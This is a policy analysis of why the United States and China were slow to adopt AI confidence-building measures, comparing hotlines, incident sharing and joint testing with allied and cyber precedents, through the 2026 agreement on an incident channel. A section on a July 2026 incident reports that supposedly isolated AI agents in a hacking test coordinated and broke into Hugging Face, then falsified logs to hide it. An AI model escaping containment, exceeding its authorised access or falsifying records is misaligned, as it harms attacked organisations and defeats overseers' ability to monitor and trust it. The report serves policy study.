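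An episode in 2025 came closer to a clash between states. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The Chinese government did not accept the charge. Espionage is deliberate, so there was no accident to explain, and a hotline call would probably have consisted of an accusation and a denial. No AI system had yet caused an incident in which one government urgently needed to tell another that it had not acted on purpose.

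These events fit the pattern from the older cases. Experts had described an inexpensive remedy by 2021, but leaders had not faced a shared danger with a clear cause. The lack of such a danger explains the missing hotline better than chip controls or China's distrust of transparency, because neither government strongly objected to a hotline but neither had an urgent reason to complete one. Xi's apparent interest in an emergency channel in 2023 supports this reading, because without urgency it led to one meeting and no hotline.

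A crisis would have done less to bring about the measures that reveal more to rivals. A rival can learn as much from detailed test results after a crisis as before one, and governments left weapons out of the 1986 convention even after fallout from Chernobyl had landed on their own fields. An AI accident in 2024 might well have led governments to set up a hotline two years earlier, but it probably would not have led them to exchange evaluations.

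Some writers think fear of AI can grow without an accident. The essay *Warning shots* argues that the number of people worried about AI has grown year after year, and very quickly since the start of 2026. It adds that job losses might create the political will to stop AI without a catastrophe. Research can also make the danger less abstract. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Officials who distrust an American warning may believe a Chinese laboratory that reaches the same conclusion. But job losses would more likely lead to domestic laws than to contact between governments, and scientists learn of test results well before presidents do.

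Waiting for an accident would in any case be a poor policy. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a useful warning has to make a strong impression and come early enough for people to act on it, and concludes that there may never be one that produces an adequate response. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren likewise urged the US and Chinese governments in September 2026 to develop channels before they needed them. They argued that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if its scope is narrow, its meetings are regular and both see some practical value in it.

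By then, Mythos in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July had somewhat alarmed both governments, but these events probably didn't amount to a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) seemed to agree, since they titled their September article on the incident channel *Before the first AI crisis*.

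## The proposals themselves: unclear, unsuited or simply recent

Governments can adopt a measure only if their officials know how to carry it out. After Chernobyl, experts drafted a treaty in weeks partly because guidelines on what to report already existed. If the proposals for AI lacked such detail, or required something nobody can do with software, governments may have declined to adopt them for reasons that had little to do with rivalry or secrecy. Governments may also have needed more time.

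### What a duty officer would need to know

Suppose the computers at several American hospitals start to fail. The program responsible changes its methods whenever defenders block it, and they trace its traffic to rented servers in Shanghai. It could be a Chinese AI agent that escaped from a test, a criminal gang's tool, a state operation or well-written malware with no AI in it. A duty officer in Washington has a line to Beijing for AI emergencies and must decide whether to use it.

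The officer would first have to decide whether this is an AI incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented cases. Under these criteria, five cases called for international coordination, two called for an alert and three were discarded. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. The officer could hardly know this before specialists had examined the program, which might take days. If she waited, her call would come too late to help the hospitals, but if she called about every clever piece of malware, Beijing would soon stop taking her calls seriously.

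The next criterion excludes anything that existing rules exclude, such as military systems, so the one case of military targeting was among the three discarded. That exclusion makes sense for a civilian regulator, but the officer would have even more reason to call if the program belonged to the Chinese armed forces.

She would also need to know how much harm justifies a call. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 uses thresholds such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without saying how developers should measure it. Both laws mostly require the harm to have happened already, which is too late for a warning. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring governments to report even a single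 case. Gomez and colleagues propose similar treatment for three kinds of AI event: a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The last might fit the hospital attack, but probably only the developer would know whether it did.

When governments discussed a United Nations directory of contacts for cyber incidents, they considered separate diplomatic, legal and technical contacts. If a technician in Beijing answered, they could examine the program but could not speak for the government, and a diplomat with that authority might know nothing about the program. In the first test of the directory, UN staff emailed the contacts and asked them to reply within 24 hours (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*), but the hospitals could not wait that long.

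The officer would also have to decide what to say. Asking whether the program is Chinese would reveal what American defenders had detected. If the program was American, explaining the mistake might mean accepting blame for damage in other countries. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggested in 2025 that the two countries agree on standard procedures for such messages and on what counts as an accidental or intentional disruption. He also wanted them to agree on ways to verify texts and voices, because AI can imitate an official on the telephone. His comments appear in the same collection as Xiao's essay on military AI.

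The 2023 workshop's catalog left out cyber risks and did not define an incident, so it would not have helped the officer much. But a government needs most of these definitions only if it has a duty to call, because it then has to know when it would be breaking its promise. An officer who may call whenever she is worried needs only a number and someone to answer. The Soviet–American hotline agreement of 1963 did not list the events that justified a message, and leaders still used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as Puscas notes. Unclear proposals therefore explain the lack of incident sharing between rivals better than they explain the lack of a hotline.

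### Nobody can rank the dangers

The usual way to decide which dangers negotiators should address first is to multiply the probability of each event by the seriousness of its effects. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings, whose proposal Xiao was answering, writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them.

Suppose officials want to compare the danger of an autonomous drone firing on a patrol boat with that of an AI system reporting a missile attack that isn't happening. If the false alarm would do a thousand times as much harm, it deserves priority whenever it is more than a thousandth as likely as the drone incident. Armed forces have published too little about their AI failures for anyone to say whether it is that likely. Two officials could sincerely disagree about which danger to put first, and neither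 could show that the other was wrong.

Sisson offers two substitutes for probability. Officials could count the foreseeable ways each type of system might start a crisis, but they would miss the ways nobody had thought of. Or they could begin with the systems closest to military use, though they would have to keep revising their forecasts. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, worries that the second method would neglect an immature technology that suddenly came into use. He would start with mature systems while monitoring the others, and would have people log AI errors by type, which would gradually supply some of the missing data.

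The lack of a ranking makes it harder to agree on rules for particular weapons. It matters much less for a hotline, which officials can use for either danger. The superpowers set up their hotline in 1963 without an accepted estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear war. Sisson herself warns policymakers not to use the uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Xiao links the lack of a method to mutual suspicion between China and the United States. If she is right, a better method would achieve little on its own, because each side would suspect the other of choosing numbers that suited it.

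### Measures made for ships and missiles

Software is harder to keep track of than a missile silo, which satellites can photograph and which will still be there next week. An inspector who checks a drone's program can't be sure what the drone will run the next day, because its operator can install a new version overnight. The operator can also show the inspector one copy and run a different version on a thousand other drones.

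Software also has both civilian and military uses. Kahl cites research on past arms control which found cooperation especially difficult when military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. He thinks AI has this problem in two ways. Programs with military uses, such as hacking tools, are likely to be on civilian networks as well as military ones. And even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which use AI. Enough openness to resolve either problem might expose weaknesses or help spies.

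Researchers knew early on that verification was difficult. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), a transcript of a panel discussion, Michael Horowitz called it "extremely tricky" to verify that a country keeps AI out of its nuclear decisions. Helen Toner, then at CSET, mentioned early research on inspectors who would plug into a system to see what was there, and described ways of checking one property of a system without revealing the rest, as a sniffer dog can check a suitcase without anyone opening it. None of these methods was ready for use. Horowitz and Toner still thought declarations could help without verification, and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR warned that governments that insisted on verification first would wait for years.

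The difficulty affects the workshop's six measures very differently:

| Measure | What a rival would have to check | How much the difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Nothing inside the software | Hardly at all |
| Incident sharing | Whether a report is true and complete | Somewhat: damage is often visible, but near misses are not |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Whether the card describes the model in use | A great deal |
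| Content provenance and watermarks | The picture or text, not the model | Somewhat: people with their own copy of a model may be able to switch the marking off |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | For red teaming, whether the tested model is the one in use | A great deal for red teaming, hardly at all for table-top exercises |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Whether the results still apply after changes to the model | A great deal for results, little for datasets |

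System cards are an example of the difficulty. According to Shoker and colleagues, cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version that the developer has trained further, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. People outside the company can also change a model. Someone further trained GPT-J, an openly available model, on posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The new version appeared on Hugging Face with its own model card, and Hugging Face later removed access to it. A card for the original GPT-J could not have described how this version would behave.

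This difficulty hardly affects the hotline, which researchers did borrow from the Cold War. It most affects system cards and shared evaluations, which grew out of the AI industry's own practice, so the criticism that proposals were borrowed from measures for hardware doesn't describe their problem well. That criticism better fits some ideas outside the workshop's list, such as inspections of autonomous weapons.

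Unsuitability probably does not explain why governments had not set up a hotline before September 2026. If it had been the main obstacle, they would probably have set up hotlines before adopting system cards, but they did roughly the opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair, because system cards spread under domestic rules, and a regulator can demand documents that a foreign government cannot.

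Some proposals avoid the difficulty by focusing on people and procedures. Kahl proposes that the two armed forces exchange their principles for testing AI and document their processes, but not their code. They would also notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. A rival could watch an exercise and compare it with the notice, as neighbours did under the Helsinki measures.

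### How long the cyber measures took

Perhaps governments were just slow to act, as they often are. The best comparison is with confidence-building measures for cyberspace, which also involve software, private companies and attacks that are hard to trace.

In 2010 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that developing such measures would be useful. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes the United States and Russia, adopted its first set in December 2013. OSCE (2013), the text of that decision, traces the work to a decision of 26 April 2012. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) says that a working group negotiated the second set from 2014 to 2016.

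The United States and Russia also reached their own agreement on cyberspace. Their officials announced in mid-2011 that they were working on measures, and Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on them in June 2013. The two countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical information, the centres that already handled notices of missile launches would also pass on questions about cyber incidents, and senior officials would have a direct telephone line. In October 2016 the Obama administration used one of these links to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning reached Russia, but much of the hacking had already happened.

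The table shows the time from the month governments first took up a measure, or talks about it, to the month they agreed. For the AI channel, the starting point is Biden and Xi's decision to hold talks.

| Measure | Governments took it up | Agreement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OSCE set | April 2012 | December 2013 | 20 |
| Second OSCE set | December 2013, after the first set | March 2016 | 27 |
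| US–Russia cyber measures | June 2011 | June 2013 | 24 |
| UN directory of contact points | July 2015 | August 2022 | 85 |
| US–China AI incident channel | November 2023 | September 2026 | 34 |

The UN directory opened on 9 May 2024, 21 months after the agreement and 106 months after the government experts had proposed it. The OSCE measures applied as soon as states chose to take part, so they had no comparable opening date. A hotline first proposed in August 2023, when the workshop's catalog appeared, would open in June 2032 if it also took 106 months.

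The AI channel took much less time than the UN directory but longer than the other three measures. The closest comparison is the US–Russia agreement, which was also between two rivals and included a line for emergencies. It took ten months less than the AI channel. But the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI risk in 2025, and without that year the AI channel would have taken 22 months, about the same as the US–Russia agreement. The change in American policy could explain the whole difference.

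Biden's officials also had less time after the decision to hold talks (14 months) than any of the cyber measures needed, so January 2025 was too early to call the effort a failure.

The proposals' recency does less to explain why governments did not adopt the more demanding measures. OSCE (2016), which restates the first set, lets each state decide how much to tell the others about cyber threats. States also promised voluntary consultations and cooperation between their national bodies. None of this required them to show a rival their hacking tools or the results of testing those tools. The cyber record gives some reason to expect lists of contacts and a few hotlines for AI, but little reason to expect rivals to exchange evaluations, even after 15 years.

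Slow adoption may also do more harm in AI than it did in cyberspace. Puscas reports complaints that changes in biology risked leaving the Biological Weapons Convention's reporting forms out of date. An AI measure that took as long to adopt as the UN directory would apply to models quite unlike those its drafters had tested.

### Whether vagueness was a cause or a result

The main objection to blaming the proposals is that diplomats rarely receive a finished text, and their job is to turn a rough idea into one. If they never did so for AI, it is probably because their governments were not interested enough to ask them.

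The UN directory is a good example of this. In 2015 it was a brief suggestion in a list of measures. The PIR Center, a Russian think tank, describes how later talks developed it, but much of the practical work came after governments agreed in 2022 to create it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Open-ended Working Group on ICTs (2021-2025)* lists papers on the subject from more than 20 governments, including China, India, Russia and Britain. UNIDIR (2023) surveyed all UN members on how the directory should work. Governments agreed on its basic rules in August 2023, and 92 had named a contact by the day the directory opened. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* puts the later number at more than 120.

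Governments put the contacts in place before settling what they would say to one another. UN officials first shared an example of a standard message in March 2025, ten months after the directory opened.

The same negotiations suggest that a lack of detail did not hold governments back. Some governments proposed practice messages and simulated emergencies in the first sessions, but Dominioni found that most others did not support these ideas then. The ideas gained support later, when governments saw them as ways to make the agreed directory work.

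Missing definitions have not stopped other measures either. Governments developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is, as participants noted at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop. In the OSCE's first set of cyber measures, states acknowledged that they might misunderstand one another because they had no agreed terms. They therefore made exchanging national lists of terms one of the measures, with a shared glossary as a later goal, according to Puscas.

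The objection is strong, but vagueness can also reduce interest. An official who is mildly in favour of an AI hotline may give up when she sees how much she would have to write before the first meeting. Cyber negotiators could copy existing regional networks of contacts, but their colleagues working on AI had no such model. Puscas thinks that some governments, particularly those with small delegations, may have lacked the capacity for another set of talks. She also found that by 2024 governments had held no advanced multilateral talks on what AI measures might look like. Lack of interest could explain this, but so could not knowing where to begin.

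Government records, which often stay closed for decades, would help to separate the two explanations. They could show whether officials spent months trying to define an AI incident and gave up, which would mean the proposals were at fault, or were never assigned the task, which would mean the problem was a lack of interest.

One could also compare detailed and vague proposals made to the same governments. Horowitz and Scharre's agreement on autonomous incidents was more detailed than the workshop's hotline, but it made no more progress. The pledge of human control over nuclear weapons was clear and succeeded, but it required little of governments, so its clarity may not have been decisive. A survey could test the effect of detail more directly. UNIDIR asked its delegates to score one list of measures. It could instead give half of them a one-line description of a hotline and the other half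 a full draft with triggers, contacts and sample messages. If the draft scored much higher, vagueness would be part of the cause.

The most useful evidence would be a sudden rise in interest while the proposals stayed much the same. Alarm about Mythos in the spring of 2026 came close to this, and within months the United States and China had agreed on a channel. This suggests that hotline proposals were vague mostly because interest was low. The evidence is weaker for incident sharing, because two governments can agree to open a line before they agree on which incidents they must report over it.

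## What comparisons between dates, partners and measures show

All six explanations are consistent with the United States and China having no AI hotline and exchanging no test results by March 2026. They make different predictions about what should have happened between friendlier governments, under a different president, or with measures that reveal less. The table lists these predictions and ends with the record up to March 2026, the last month before alarm about Mythos changed the conditions.

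| Explanation | By partner | By date | By measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry and chip controls | Allies adopt measures, rivals do not | Little change while the rivalry lasts | Measures that would help a competitor do worst |
| Chinese distrust of military transparency | Pairs without China have no special difficulty | Little change | China refuses military measures and accepts civilian ones |
| Secrecy and limited power over developers | Even allies share few test results | More sharing as governments gain access to models | Hotlines meet no obstacle |
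| The turn in US policy | All of Washington's partnerships suffer | A break in January 2025 | No particular order |
| No crisis | Nobody acts, allies included | Inaction until a shock | No particular order before the shock |
| Faulty proposals | Allies have as much trouble as rivals | Slow progress as drafts improve | The clearest measures come first |
| *Record to March 2026* | Allies tested models together; the United States and China did not | Talks with China lapsed after January 2025; allied testing went on | The United States and China agreed on a nuclear statement, but on neither a hotline nor an exchange of tests |

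### Allies as the control

Britain offers the closest comparison with China, because the main difference for American officials was that Britain was an ally. In dealing with either country, they faced the same companies, the same trade secrets and the same rough proposals, and no AI crisis had frightened anyone.

The UK and US governments signed an agreement on AI testing on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, consider exchanging staff and test at least one publicly accessible model together. They would also share information, but only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. The exception for contracts gave companies some control over what was shared, since a developer could make confidentiality a condition of access to its model.

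The institutes soon went further and tested two models before their release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute used 40 public hacking tasks, and the UK institute used 47, of which 32 were private.

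The institutes published their findings four weeks after Anthropic released its Claude model. The British institute left out its biology results, and did so again in December when the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. This kept the results from the public, and so from China, but not necessarily from the Americans. The published findings were fairly harmless. Claude solved 32.5 per cent of the American hacking tasks, against 35 per cent for the best of the older models, and o1 was mostly on a par with its predecessors, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether they would have published a result that showed a dangerous jump in capability.

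In November 2024 the two institutes also joined a new international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on three public benchmarks. Their scores on one of these, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to how they extracted the answers and limited their length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the other two.

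This episode is evidence against the explanation that the proposals themselves were at fault. Sharing evaluations was among the least precise ideas in the 2023 catalog, and the institutes could not even agree on a school mathematics score. They worked on this imprecision first and resolved the disagreement over the score within weeks. American and Chinese testers who exchanged only scores would have found the same gap, but they would have had to show each other their code to explain it.

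The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two open models in ten languages. France also let the British run hacking tests that France had developed for internal use, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). So allies shared some unpublished material. In the third exercise, in July 2025, nine members tested whether AI agents would leak private information, help with fraud or break into computers. They took most tasks from public benchmarks and did not name the models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, write that the results were "not the primary focus", because the members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

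Two close allies thus worked on unreleased models, partly with private tasks, while the larger group worked mostly with public material. This roughly fits the idea that governments share less in larger groups. But most members of the larger group probably had no access to unreleased models, and a new group would sensibly begin with easy tests. The members had still not decided what to share in February 2026, when they listed it as an open question in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from UK AISI, the British institute. Secrecy therefore limited what allies exchanged but did not stop the exchanges.

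The lack of a crisis also did not stop Britain and the United States from cooperating. But Britain is an imperfect control, because allies and rivals want different things from an exchange. British officials wanted to learn how to test models and to divide the work. They did not need reassurance that the United States would not attack them, so the cooperation resembled a confidence-building measure without having its purpose. The comparison is useless for hotlines, because American and British officials can already telephone each other about anything.

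Other pairs of rivals would make a better control. India and Pakistan, for example, were not in a dispute with each other over advanced chips or a race with each other to build artificial general intelligence, yet no public record shows that they adopted a confidence-building measure for AI. Governments can evidently neglect such measures even when they have no dispute over chips. But India and Pakistan also had less to discuss, because neither had frontier developers like those in the United States and China.

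### Before and after January 2025

The change in American policy is easiest to see in which international texts on AI the government accepted. Of eight texts from February 2023 to February 2026, the United States accepted all six that came up under Biden and neither of the two that came up under Trump. Three of the eight are civilian (the declaration of the British safety summit at Bletchley Park, a United Nations resolution of March 2024 and the Paris summit statement), and five are military (the three REAIM documents, the Political Declaration and the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons). If the two refusals had been distributed at random among the eight texts, the chance of both falling after January 2025 would have been 1 in 28. The change was not total, since the Trump administration reportedly let another UN resolution on AI pass in August 2025.

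Testing with Britain had no such break. In September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, the renamed American institute, had worked with its British counterpart to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The same month the two governments signed a technology deal that, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

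American involvement in the network declined for a while. The United States helped lead the first exercise, contributed only comments and analysis to the second, and is not among the participants that UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists for the third. Such lists can be incomplete, though. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) omits the Americans from the second exercise, although the network's own report credits them. The second exercise took place only three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so Biden's officials may have decided on the smaller role.

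In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego. Members dropped "safety" from the network's name at the meeting and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed countering "authoritarian influence" as one of America's aims in taking part. So the Trump administration was willing to work with other governments on testing, and saw the work partly as a way to compete with China.

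Under the Trump administration, the AI dialogue with Beijing lapsed while the British partnership continued. A general dislike of international cooperation on AI should have hurt both about equally, so the dialogue probably lapsed because of both the change of policy and the rivalry with China. The change of administration doesn't explain the lack of a hotline or an exchange of evaluations with China, since neither existed under Biden or in the first 14 months of Trump's second term.

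### Cheap measures and revealing ones

A hotline discloses less than an exchange of tests, so if fear of disclosure had been the main obstacle, the United States and China should have set up a hotline well before they considered exchanging tests. By March 2026 they had neither a hotline nor an exchange of tests, which fits poorly with explanations based on secrecy, distrust of military transparency or fear of helping a competitor.

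The effort a measure required may have mattered as much as secrecy, especially when neither side was in a hurry. The nuclear statement, the two sides' only agreement, required no work after the leaders had agreed on it, whereas a hotline needs procedures and staff on duty day and night.

A proposal's clarity is a poor predictor of how early governments adopted it. A hotline is among the simplest proposals, but governments first required incident reports and labels on AI-made content. Both had known defects, but governments wanted them for domestic reasons.

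China's choices between civilian and military texts fit the theory of distrust fairly well. Of the eight texts, China accepted all three civilian ones and two of the five military ones. The UN resolution of March 2024 is the most informative because, as Camp and Bachman record, the United States sponsored it and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. Four months earlier, China had not joined the American declaration on military AI. American authorship alone therefore did not stop China from supporting a text, though China may have supported the resolution because it went through the UN rather than because its subject was civilian.

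This pattern could also be due to chance. China accepted five of the eight texts. If the subject had made no difference to China's choices, those five would still have included all three civilian texts about 18 per cent of the time (10/56). The result depends heavily on which texts one counts. Camp and Bachman note that China has not adopted the OECD's civilian AI principles of 2019. If those are included, China accepted three of four civilian texts, and the probability of it accepting at least that many by chance doubles to about 36 per cent (45/126).

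### How little four cases can separate

Each of the six causes can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations. US relations with China and Britain cover four of them. Under Biden, every cause except the turn in US policy was present in relations with China, and after January 2025 all six were. With Britain, secrecy, the lack of a crisis and faulty proposals were present throughout, and the turn in US policy was added in 2025. The American and British institutes worked together on testing in both periods, but the American and Chinese governments did not in either.

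The allies tested models jointly despite secrecy, faulty proposals and the lack of a crisis, so those three factors together were not enough to prevent joint testing. The allies continued after US policy changed in January 2025. This weakens the case that any one of these four factors fully explains why governments did not adopt most of the proposed measures. It weakens the case for faulty proposals most, because the allies met exactly the difficulty that had been predicted and overcame it.

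The four causes may still have mattered in combination with rivalry. A company that let Washington show its trade secrets to London might well have refused to let Washington show them to Beijing. Governments may also need a shock before they agree to measures with rivals. The British case cannot rule this out, because there is little mistrust between allies for a crisis to overcome.

The effects of rivalry and of Chinese distrust of transparency are even harder to separate. Both were present in the two Chinese cases and absent from the two British ones, so these cases support both explanations equally. Separating them would require a rival of the United States that was open about its armed forces, or a secretive state that was not a rival, and neither is easy to find among countries with advanced AI. The Chinese border agreements of the 1990s help a little. China signed them with neighbours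 it was not trying to overtake, which suggests that the identity of the partner matters more than secrecy itself.

There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be, because two governments decided most of the outcomes and one president's preferences could affect several at once. Trump's victory in 2024 influenced the American response to the Paris text, the A Coruña text, the network and the dialogue with China, so these are closer to one observation than to four. The figure of one in 28 therefore overstates the evidence, since it treats each signature as a separate decision.

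Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who now writes down what an explanation predicted for 2024 already knows what happened and can hardly avoid choosing wording that makes the explanation succeed or fail. An example is the prediction that the lack of a crisis would lead to inaction "everywhere". The explanation fails only because of that word, which its defenders would not have chosen.

The comparison is therefore consistent with two explanations for the missing hotline. The rivalry and the distrust that went with it may have been enough to prevent agreement whatever else happened, or they may only have made agreement unlikely until a shock frightened both governments. The two explanations imply the same outcome up to March 2026, and would imply different outcomes only if such a shock occurred while the rivalry continued.

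## The 2026 agreements between the United States and China as a test

A shock of this kind came in April 2026 with Anthropic's model Mythos. Over the next seven months, the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue about AI, agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, reached an understanding about military decisions. They kept competing, and in November the United States tightened its chip controls again. But the two presidents were also bargaining over tariffs, so fear of AI is not the only possible reason they agreed.

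### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Many people in the American government and the AI industry regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon. According to the Los Angeles Times, they thought it could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Chinese specialists also worried about falling behind. Remler, the former State Department official, said the model had impressed many of them "to the point of despair". Leaders of Chinese laboratories had complained for months that they lacked computing power, and some had said they might never catch up.

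The White House changed course within weeks. On the Sunday before Trump's state visit to China in May, a senior official told reporters that the administration wanted a channel for talking with China about AI, like those it already had on other sensitive subjects, though its form was "yet to be determined". Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested during the transition, said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

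According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks this among the most important results of the summit. But Trump and Xi did not set up a channel in Beijing. Theirs was only an agreement to talk, like the one at Woodside, which led to a single meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as more like "setting up the table" than a negotiation.

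### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test run by OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data.

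Mythos showed what harm people could deliberately cause with a model, while the July attack showed that agents could cause harm nobody had ordered. A hotline is most useful for explaining the second kind of event. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Beijing would have had to guess whether an American spy agency was responsible. But they attacked a company that was not part of the Chinese state, so the two governments had nothing to explain to each other.

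The attack also came too late to explain why the governments were talking. The Chinese spokesman announced the dialogue 58 days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by 21 July officials were planning talks for September, ahead of a visit by Xi on the 24th. They are unlikely to have arranged all of this in the five days after the disclosure.

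The attack may instead have influenced what the two governments discussed. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a September report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Runaway AI had seemed theoretical to the Chinese in Geneva, but after July the Americans could point to a real case.

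### The September talks and the two announcements

Before the formal talks, Kratsios spoke with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, and Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

On 20 September, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said the talks had not covered export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, Stanciuc reports. Li called the talks "not bad". The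 Chinese account mentioned AI but not Bessent's proposal.

The United States and China discussed AI as part of a trade negotiation. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for the Chinese commerce ministry says the two countries held an AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The governments had already met in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only under that mechanism. The same round of talks dealt with tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the tariff truce. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report of the briefing, names He and Bessent as the two leads on AI. Diplomats and technology specialists had led the delegations in Geneva.

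Xi then visited Washington. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which the table compares. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

| Point | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
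|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

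The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it super intelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text did not use the term. The other differences are small. Both governments announced the same commitment on the channel, so neither could later claim that the other had invented it.

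The governments committed to little, however. Neither passage on the channel requires them to warn each other, and Berkowitz points out that the White House did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism", and the governments announced a "communication channel", which sounds less binding. The change of wording may mean little, because Bessent had presented his own proposal as a way of communicating, not as anything like a treaty.

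At the same time, the governments announced that they would speed up work on military crisis communications and continue to cooperate through a new Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News found no major breakthroughs.

### An unfinished channel

Chinese negotiators left the details for later because they were short of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian on what the November dialogue might cover. The account had been suspicious of safety talks before the summit but was now more hopeful. It wanted the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for the Chinese government,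 but an account this close to the state would probably not have asked for binding duties that the government had already ruled out.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, would cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down, which would probably exclude the break-in. Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it, so governments would mostly use the channel to report accidents.

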